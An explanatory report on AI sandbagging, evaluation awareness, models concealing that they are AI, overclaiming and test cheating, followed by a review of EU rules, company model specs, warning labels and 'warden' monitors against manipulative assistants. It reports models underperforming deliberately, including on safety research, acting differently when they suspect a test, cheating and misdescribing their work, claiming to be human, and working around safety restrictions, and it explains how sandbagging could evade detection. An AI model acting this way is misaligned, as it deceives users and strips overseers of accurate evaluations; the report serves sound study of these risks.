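Suppose a model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly in an ordinary test. The testers then give it 100 new questions of the same difficulty and tell it that a high score will lead to restrictions. This time it gets 45. Both scores depend partly on luck, because other questions would have given slightly different results. The standard error estimates how large that variation typically is. For the difference between these two scores it is:

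√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points

The gap of 37 points is nearly six standard errors, which luck would almost never produce.

If the second score had been 77, the gap would have been 5 points, with a standard error of 5.7. A model trying its best on both tests would often show a gap that large, so the result would not be reliable evidence that the model held back. A test of this size could easily miss a model that held back only slightly. For a five-point gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold, the testers would need about 520 questions in each condition.

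Even the large gap proves only that the warning changed the score. The extra text might have confused the model, or the model might have read the warning as a request to do badly. Testers can check this with a second warning of the same length that says a low score will lead to the restrictions. If the model does badly only when a high score would lead to them, sandbagging is the most likely explanation.

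A single test is sometimes enough to detect a model hiding what it knows. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests, so a model that scored 10 probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. If it avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, it must know about 60, because guessing on the other 40 would give about 10 correct answers.

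*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who exaggerate a mental impairment. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that Llama-3-8B complied with the instruction in this way. The habit is itself a clue that a model is underperforming deliberately, but the follow-up warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's pattern of answers as well as its score.

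A model can also score below chance without hiding what it knows. If it always picked the first option and the right answer came first only 10 times, it would score 10, so testers need to shuffle the options. It might also have learned some popular myths as fact, and the test may offer those as wrong answers. A model that was hiding its knowledge would do best to aim for 25, a score this method would not flag.

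### Underperforming on instruction, 2024 and 2025

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on language in apes, describes an early set of experiments that Teun van der Weij and colleagues ran in 2024. They instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did worse under that instruction, although it readily gave the correct answers under a control instruction. It could also do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping its general performance.

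This result showed that a developer, or anyone else who controls a model's instructions, could make the model look safer than it is. Because the model was instructed to do this, the result did not show that a model would do it without being told to.

In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found behaviour closer to the old prediction. It gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. The model also received information that its developers would not deploy it if it answered more than 50% of the test questions correctly. It scored lower with this information than without it, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

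Researchers disagree about how to describe this. *Below-Chance Blindness* counts it as spontaneous, because nobody told the model to give wrong answers. *Lessons from a Chimp* calls the 50% rule a "secondary instruction", which suggests that Apollo had more or less told the model what to do. The second description seems more accurate, because Apollo supplied the goal, the threat to the goal and the exact score to stay below, and the model only had to connect them. Most overseers would also approve of the goal, whereas the treacherous turn argument concerns goals they would reject. Still, the experiment showed that a model could work out for itself that a low score would serve its goal, and act on that.

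More capable models seem to be better at underperforming on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment that first measured models' normal scores on MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects, and then asked them to hit particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions sandbagged more readily, and several commercial models did so markedly. This makes sense, because a model that has to score exactly 50% must know most of the answers and keep track of how many it has deliberately got wrong. The small models that resorted to choosing favourite answer positions apparently could not control their scores that precisely.

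### What institutes and developers found in 2026

At the start of 2026, the evidence on sandbagging seemed fairly clear. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The law firm CMS, summarizing the report in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), wrote that models could sometimes sandbag "when prompted to do so", but that there was not yet evidence that they attempted it spontaneously.

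Developers have since made the question part of their routine safety reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

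A month later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that monitoring of the model's use inside the company had found no sandbagging. The monitoring did find rare misbehaviour of other kinds. For example, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around a safety restriction to finish a user's task.

The zero for sandbagging is less informative than it looks, because a single conversation can't show whether the model could have done better. A model that works around a restriction leaves a visible action in the log, but one that holds back leaves only a mediocre answer, and capable models also give many mediocre answers when they aren't holding back. Detecting sandbagging requires a comparison like the one in the first invented example, where the same model attempts the same work when doing it well has no bad consequences for it.

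By November, however, Mowshowitz (2026) had discussed evidence in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that an OpenAI model was quietly doing worse than it could on AI safety research. He called silent sabotage of such research "perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do".

If the finding holds up, it is no longer true that models sandbag only when instructed to. This would also matter in practice, because developers increasingly hand research to AI agents and could mistake an agent's weak result for a real dead end. But some of the poor work could be unannounced refusal, since safety research often requires a model to produce or study harmful behaviour, which it has been trained to avoid. That would still be a serious fault, because the researchers would not know they were getting less than the model's best, but it would not show that the model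 planned to preserve its own freedom or that of its successors.

Better detection would help settle such cases. In December 2025, AISI tested ten methods in an "auditing game", in which investigators try to identify the models that are sandbagging. Methods that measure only accuracy are not enough, because experimenters had already defeated one in 2025, according to the option-order study. One alternative is to add random noise to a model's internal workings. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging, so a higher score suggests that the noise has disrupted sandbagging.

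### When the model suspects a test

Most of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. If it can tell when people are testing it, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, and a low score is weaker evidence of inability.

Late-2026 findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 show how common suspicion of being tested has become. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own automated audits, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made.

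The 43% figure comes from Anthropic's system card for the model, as reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, released earlier in the year. As cheema points out, the 43% figure does not show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to close to the level of US models.

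A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can greatly change a model's behaviour. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. A tester who used only the prompt with the added sentence would have underestimated the original rate almost fivefold. The rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, chose the added sentence as the most "telling" of the changes tried in an earlier post, and calls the results very tentative.

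OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where an agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

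The two results may agree, because the sentence added for Fable 5.2 mentioned both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. A model's behavior seems to depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it has noticed the test. For instance, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would respect in real use.

Test awareness can inflate measured ability too. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and found cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

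This evidence supports one premise of the concealment argument, that the system knows people are judging it. That was speculation in 2014 but is now often true of leading models. There is much less support for the premises that the system has a goal its overseers would reject and that it would wait for a later opportunity.

### Whether a chatbot admits to being one

A model could also hide a simpler fact, that it is AI. AISI's *RealityTest*, which Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues released in June 2026, measures how often models reveal this when people try to find out. The researchers asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would check whether they were talking to a machine in situations such as a customer service chat or a dating app. They collected 3,152 questions in five languages.

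Only 31% of people asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Others asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or requested a cupcake recipe, presumably because a human customer service agent would be less likely to give one. People were especially reluctant to ask on dating apps, perhaps because the question would offend a real match.

The researchers tested the questions on 17 text models and six speech models. When people asked directly, the text models said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Newer models can disclose this far more often than older ones from the same company, as when GPT-4o did so in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%. But the wording of the question explained 26% to 37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10% to 18%. Models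 were also less likely to disclose in scenarios involving a scam or a fake dating profile.

A single sentence from the operator telling the model to hide its identity cut disclosure rates to between 3% and 27% across all the models. Claude Opus's rate fell from almost 90% to under 5%. This is an uncomfortable result given Anthropic's rule against claiming to be human, but it is not as bad as a 95% rate of lying, because a model that changed the subject would also count as not disclosing. The researchers counted evasion separately from explicit claims to be human.

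*Self-Transparency Failures in Expert Persona LLMs* supports the view that models hide their identity mostly because they are playing an assigned role. The researchers gave open models professional roles, then asked them where they had trained or gained their experience. Models disclosed that they were AI 60.1% of the time when playing a financial adviser, but only 24.1% of the time when playing a neurosurgeon. Explicit permission to disclose raised the rate across roles from 23.7% to 65.8%. Larger models were not reliably more or less honest. A model with 14 billion parameters disclosed 61% of the time, while one with 70 billion did so only 4% of the time.

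Role-play does not explain every case of concealment. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models on longer tasks. All eight hid that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it. These uninstructed claims resemble the CAPTCHA incident described earlier and are the clearest evidence here that models will conceal something about themselves to achieve a goal. However, the goal came from the task and the lie served it immediately, whereas a treacherous turn would require waiting.

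### Trust won by understatement

The original prediction was about winning people's trust as well as scoring low on tests. No experiment, system card or institute report discussed so far describes a model understating its capabilities to ordinary users in order to gain their trust.

That absence is only modest evidence, because sandbagging experiments mainly compare test scores and the identity studies are about whether a speaker is human. Neither kind of study would detect a chatbot that told a user it was hopeless at persuasion when it was very good at it.

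The nearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its *System Card* described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people build advanced language models. Anthropic hid these limits from users, though it did not hide its limits on biology and cybersecurity. A user who asked for such help would have seen a weaker model than the one Anthropic had built, without knowing why. By 11 June, two days after publication, Anthropic was calling this the initial version of the safeguards. Under the definition used so far, this is capability concealment, but the company chose it, and its stated purpose was to avoid speeding up AI development by others. Users cannot distinguish this from sandbagging by the model, which is a good reason for developers to disclose the limits they set.

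The report about GPT-6 Astra also fits the prediction only partly. Poor work on safety research could help a misaligned model by leaving its developers less able to detect or correct its faults. But it could also make the model less useful to the people deciding how much to rely on it. It looks more like a fault in one kind of work than the patient effort to win trust that Bostrom imagined.

### Models that claim too much

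In everyday use, chatbots overstate what they know and have done more often than they understate it, partly because of how developers and testers score answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 hard questions would average 10 points by guessing and get none by answering "I don't know". Guessing would also produce about 90 confident errors, but these would not lower its score.

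With a penalty of w points for each wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above w ÷ (1 + w). This threshold is 20% for a penalty of a quarter of a point and 50% for a penalty of a full point. Many tests have no penalty, and training that rewards the same kind of score will teach a model to guess.

Mythos 5.1's results show how little can be learned from a single score about whether a model hides what it can do. On factual questions it had to answer from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so users have to find out which of the extra answers are wrong. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

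Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work when helping with scientific research. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes described its programs as using slightly different numbers from those in the code, which made the solutions look legitimate. The model's account was so convincing that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged the solutions as cheating by mistake.

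Cheating on tests has a similar effect, since it makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time. These rates are already dated, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a December finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat far less.

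Overclaiming is good evidence against today's models being generally modest about their abilities in order to seem harmless, but much weaker evidence against selective concealment. In the old argument, a system would still show off the abilities that people pay for, so a model could guess freely at trivia, exaggerate the originality of its research and still hold back on a test of whether it can break into a network. Overclaiming does suggest that precise sandbagging would be difficult, because a model that cannot tell its knowledge from its guesses will find it hard to choose which right answers to withhold.

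## Rules and safeguards meant to keep AI persuasion honest, 2024 to 2026

Governments and AI companies wrote many of their rules about manipulation before the large trials of AI persuasion had produced results. Some rules forbid certain conduct, and others require developers to assess how manipulative a model could be. Researchers have also tested ways to protect users directly, including warnings, labels and a second AI that monitors the conversation.

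### What EU law bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers companies that supply such a system and anyone who uses one. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the opening of the ban, and Algolia's *Article 5*, a searchable copy of the provisional text, has more of it. A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

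1. The system uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban applies even without intent to manipulate. If a company's chatbot learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, as one did with 2% of its users, the company therefore could not defend it merely by saying that it had never asked the chatbot to do so.

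The harm condition excludes most of the persuasion discussed so far. In the budgeting app example, the true but one-sided message costs the user $6 in a normal month, and even the false deadline costs little more. If a one-sided argument cost someone their savings, the harm would be serious enough, and the dispute would be about whether leaving out a fact is a deceptive technique. A change of political opinion is not itself a decision, so it would not meet the third condition until the person acted on it.

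The third condition is also hard to prove for an individual. In DeepMind's finance studies, 62% of the people who began on the opposite side from an AI with a covert goal changed sides, compared with 35% of those who read cards. If the AI also persuaded everyone the cards would have persuaded, it made the difference for 27 of every 62 people who switched, or 44%. It is slightly more likely than not that any one of them would have switched after reading the cards instead. The Act also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, which a regulator with trial data could show much more easily.

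### Rules about what a model could do

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is aimed at developers of the most advanced models. It is voluntary, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that companies that do not follow it may face closer scrutiny, because they must show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

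Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers. Unlike Article 5, this definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

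The code's emphasis on conversation fits the evidence well, since conversations in the political trials persuaded people more than written messages from the same model. Personal information added very little to persuasion, so there is less support for the code's emphasis on personalised targeting. The code also requires evaluators to minimise the risk of sandbagging, which is sensible if a model might hide its skill at manipulation.

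Signatories define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, so the code sets no fixed limit on persuasiveness. There is also no settled method for determining how persuasion would lead to harm. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce was still discussing how to identify such scenarios at its third meeting.

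Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. King describes an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could cause severe harm. This level covers misuse by people, whereas the old argument concerned a system manipulating people for its own ends. DeepMind's tests could still provide evidence about that risk, since a model that can manipulate people for a criminal could probably do so for itself.

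OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, which governs its testing for the most serious dangers. Persuasion had been one of the framework's four tracked categories since 2023. OpenAI said it did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

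This reasoning is defensible. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, covert political persuasion had very little effect, and nothing in the trials suggests that today's models could cause a catastrophe by talking. But persuasion can still be worth measuring even if it isn't a catastrophic risk. Routine testing before release is a good way to catch unplanned jumps in persuasiveness, and the jump between two versions of GPT-4o may have been unplanned.

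### What companies want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, sets rules for individual conversations. The company revised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company did so because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version is organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and supporting human agency means helping people understand their options and make their own choices.

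*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies to manipulating people for their own good. A model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model that Williams and colleagues trained would break this rule, since it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

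The 2025 Spec dealt more directly with hidden aims. OpenAI said its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and be objective by default. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that developers building on the models could change their style or give them specialised roles, but could not have them pretend to be neutral while secretly promoting an agenda. The Spec also barred the models from steering users by emphasising some relevant viewpoints and leaving out others. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

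Anthropic's description of Claude's intended behaviour, in the version online in May 2026, forbids hidden agendas and selective emphasis. It also treats influence as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not want to be open about it or the person would be upset to discover it. This test does not depend on recognising a particular tactic, so it could apply to methods of persuasion that nobody has named yet.

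These documents state what the companies intend, but models do not always comply. For example, Claude Opus usually stopped revealing that it was an AI when AISI's testers added a one-sentence instruction to hide this.

### An honest argument for an undisclosed preference

Suppose an insurance comparison app earns a higher commission on plan A than on plan B. Plan A costs less per month and plan B pays more of each claim, so they are about equally good for a typical user. The operator tells the app's AI assistant to favour plan A without saying anything false. The assistant explains the lower price, answers every question truthfully and never mentions the commission.

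| Rule | Does it forbid this? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Almost certainly not | The plans are about equally good, so there is no significant harm |
| EU code of practice | No | It asks model developers to assess large-scale risks and does not regulate one app's sales |
| DeepMind's threshold | No | It concerns abilities that could lead to severe harm |
| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | Yes, if the assistant presents itself as neutral | Developers may not combine apparent neutrality with a secret agenda |
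| Anthropic's description of Claude | Probably | Claude may not pursue a hidden agenda |

The answer for Claude is less certain because Anthropic lets it keep an operator's instructions confidential. Not mentioning the commission might count as discretion if users expected a sales assistant. But people use a comparison app because they expect it to be impartial, and most would be annoyed to learn about the commission, so the assistant fails Anthropic's test.

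None of the AI-specific rules with legal force would stop this assistant. Other laws might, since EU consumer law can treat failing to reveal a practice's commercial purpose as misleading. The two company documents forbid what the assistant does, or probably do, but the companies enforce them on their own customers. Maginative reports that OpenAI may restrict or withdraw a developer's access for breaking its policies. OpenAI would first have to notice the violation, and each conversation would look like good advice. Someone would need to compare many conversations, or read the operator's instructions, to discover that the assistant nearly always preferred the same plan.

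A harm threshold makes sense for a law with heavy penalties, since much advertising might otherwise be illegal. However, it deals poorly with small harms to many people. If plan A were worse by €30 a year and the assistant steered a million people towards it, they would lose €30 million a year in total. A duty to disclose the commission would be milder, but it might not change what people choose. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot had just as much influence after the researchers disclosed the bank's interest.

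### Warnings that people believe but do not use

Warnings seem an obvious protection because they tell people to be careful but leave them free to use the system. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a test of warnings in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which people wrote short essays while an AI writing assistant suggested phrases that favoured one side.

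In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw suggestions favouring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, though this group may differ from the rest in other ways.

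The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four subjects, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. They warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most of them firmly denied that it had influenced them.

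The researchers don't know why writing with the assistant changes people's minds. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or they may find the suggested arguments easier to remember. Either way, the influence works partly through people's own sentences, and a warning about the assistant would do little to counter it. The experiments measured only short-term change, so the shift may fade, as the effects of the political conversations did.

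A warning about flattery had a similar result. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was an AI, the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

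The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no effect. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to use it again by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people remained just as convinced that they had been in the right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

The warnings may still have had some effect. The data are compatible with the stronger warnings having reduced people's belief that they were in the right by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter. Still, any benefit was small, and smaller than the people proposing such labels probably hope. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the warnings did not affect how far people felt understood and cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings.

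Such a warning could even do harm if it led legislators or users to think they had dealt with the problem. But it could still help if it made people return less often to a flattering chatbot, because they would hear less flattery, even if each conversation affected them as much as before.

### Labels on messages written by AI

The AI Act also requires labels on some AI-generated content. Two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels make messages less persuasive. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants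 were told that the writer was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the writer.

Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about two points. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so the difference was not small because people ignored the label. Older participants were somewhat less persuaded by a message labelled as AI than by one labelled as human.

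This is weaker evidence against labels than it appears, because the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument should persuade people equally well whoever wrote it. A label that made people discount accurate evidence would not obviously be an improvement. A useful label would make people more sceptical of false messages in particular. In a separate study covered by The Debrief, a science news site, AI labels made correct information less believable and misinformation more believable.

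Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people held firm views on, and wrote messages that relied on evidence. They suggest that a label might matter more for a message falsely presented as a personal story. People may also have a right to know who or what is addressing them, whether or not knowing changes their minds.

### A second model that watches the conversation

A general warning leaves users to work out when the AI is misleading them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model, called a "warden", that helps them do this. The warden reads the conversation as it happens and can send the user a private note of two or three sentences, explaining the problem and suggesting what to do. It cannot see the first model's reasoning or block its messages.

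Wachowiak and colleagues tested the idea with 120 people, each of whom made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose a job candidate, decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could read, picked a business plan, and invested in one of three funds. The AI gave honest help with two of the decisions, chosen at random, and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as selling the fund with a high broker's fee. About half of the participants had a warden for all four decisions.

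| Outcome | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| People chose what the AI with a hidden goal wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| AI agents did so, in simulations | 34.7% | 12.3% |

The warden reduced the hidden-goal AI's success by 45 points in the investment decision, 39 in file access and 38 in the business plan. The 19-point reduction in hiring could have been chance. The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it was watching. In the simulations of 14 kinds of decision, a warden no more capable than the agent it protected reduced the manipulator's success to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. These results are encouraging for efforts to supervise AI models with less capable ones.

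The warden may have succeeded where the banners failed because its advice was specific. In the investment decision, it told one user that the AI was playing down the expected returns and advised them to stick to their own calculation. When the researchers limited the warden to sending simulated users a fixed risk warning, the manipulator succeeded 23 points more often than when the warden could explain its warnings. But AI agents followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so this result may not carry over to people.

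The warden's main drawback is false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often than people without one, though with so few participants this could be chance. In hiring, the warden wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some false alarms did little damage. When the warden flagged a reasonable request to read a folder, users typically offered to send the particular files instead.

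Half of the AIs in the trial were trying to manipulate people, which is presumably far more than in ordinary life. If 10 in 1,000 conversations involved a hidden goal, a warden performing as it did in the trial would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a warden does more good than harm only where more than about 20% of conversations involve a hidden goal. If falling for manipulation is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for large investments or access to private files than for constant use.

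The trial does not show how the warden influenced people. They may have reasoned better after reading its notes, or they may have just deferred to a second AI, which they rated 3.9 out of 5 for trust. If they deferred, the protection depends on the quality of the second AI, and a biased warden would itself be persuading people who had been told to trust it. The researchers also did not instruct the manipulative model to evade a warden, so the result may overstate the protection against an AI that can detect that it is being monitored.

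The assistant in the insurance app would be an especially hard case for a warden. In the trial, the option the assistant secretly promoted was usually worse, and the warden could cite numbers to show it. But the insurance assistant makes true statements about a reasonable plan. A warden that objected to them would have to object equally to an honest adviser who preferred plan A, because the two conversations could be identical.

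### Asking first and presenting both sides

Other proposals would change the AI itself. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could include several perspectives in their answers, or ask questions that help people reason through a situation before the model offers any approval. The paper on the analysts' trial makes similar suggestions for AI agents. None of the studies described here has tested whether either method protects people. Researchers have, however, tried telling a model to be accurate, which greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories.

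Asking for the user's view first lets the model know what the user wants to hear, a drawback that supporters of this approach need to address. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that even a profile of the user made models agree too readily, so an agent that asked first might flatter people more, even if it steered them less.

Presenting both sides would help most in cases like the insurance app, where both options are reasonable and the user mainly needs to hear the case for the other one. It would work poorly for the theory about aircraft trails, because equal treatment would make a false claim look respectable. A model with a hidden objective could also technically follow the rule by giving three strong arguments for its own side and three weak ones for the other.

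Having a separate model argue the other side would make that harder. Wachowiak and colleagues mention this approach, which comes from research on supervising capable AI and has two models argue against each other in front of a weaker judge. Researchers could test it by repeating the analysts' trial with a second agent that argued for whichever option the first did not favour, and measuring how much of the 72-point effect remained.
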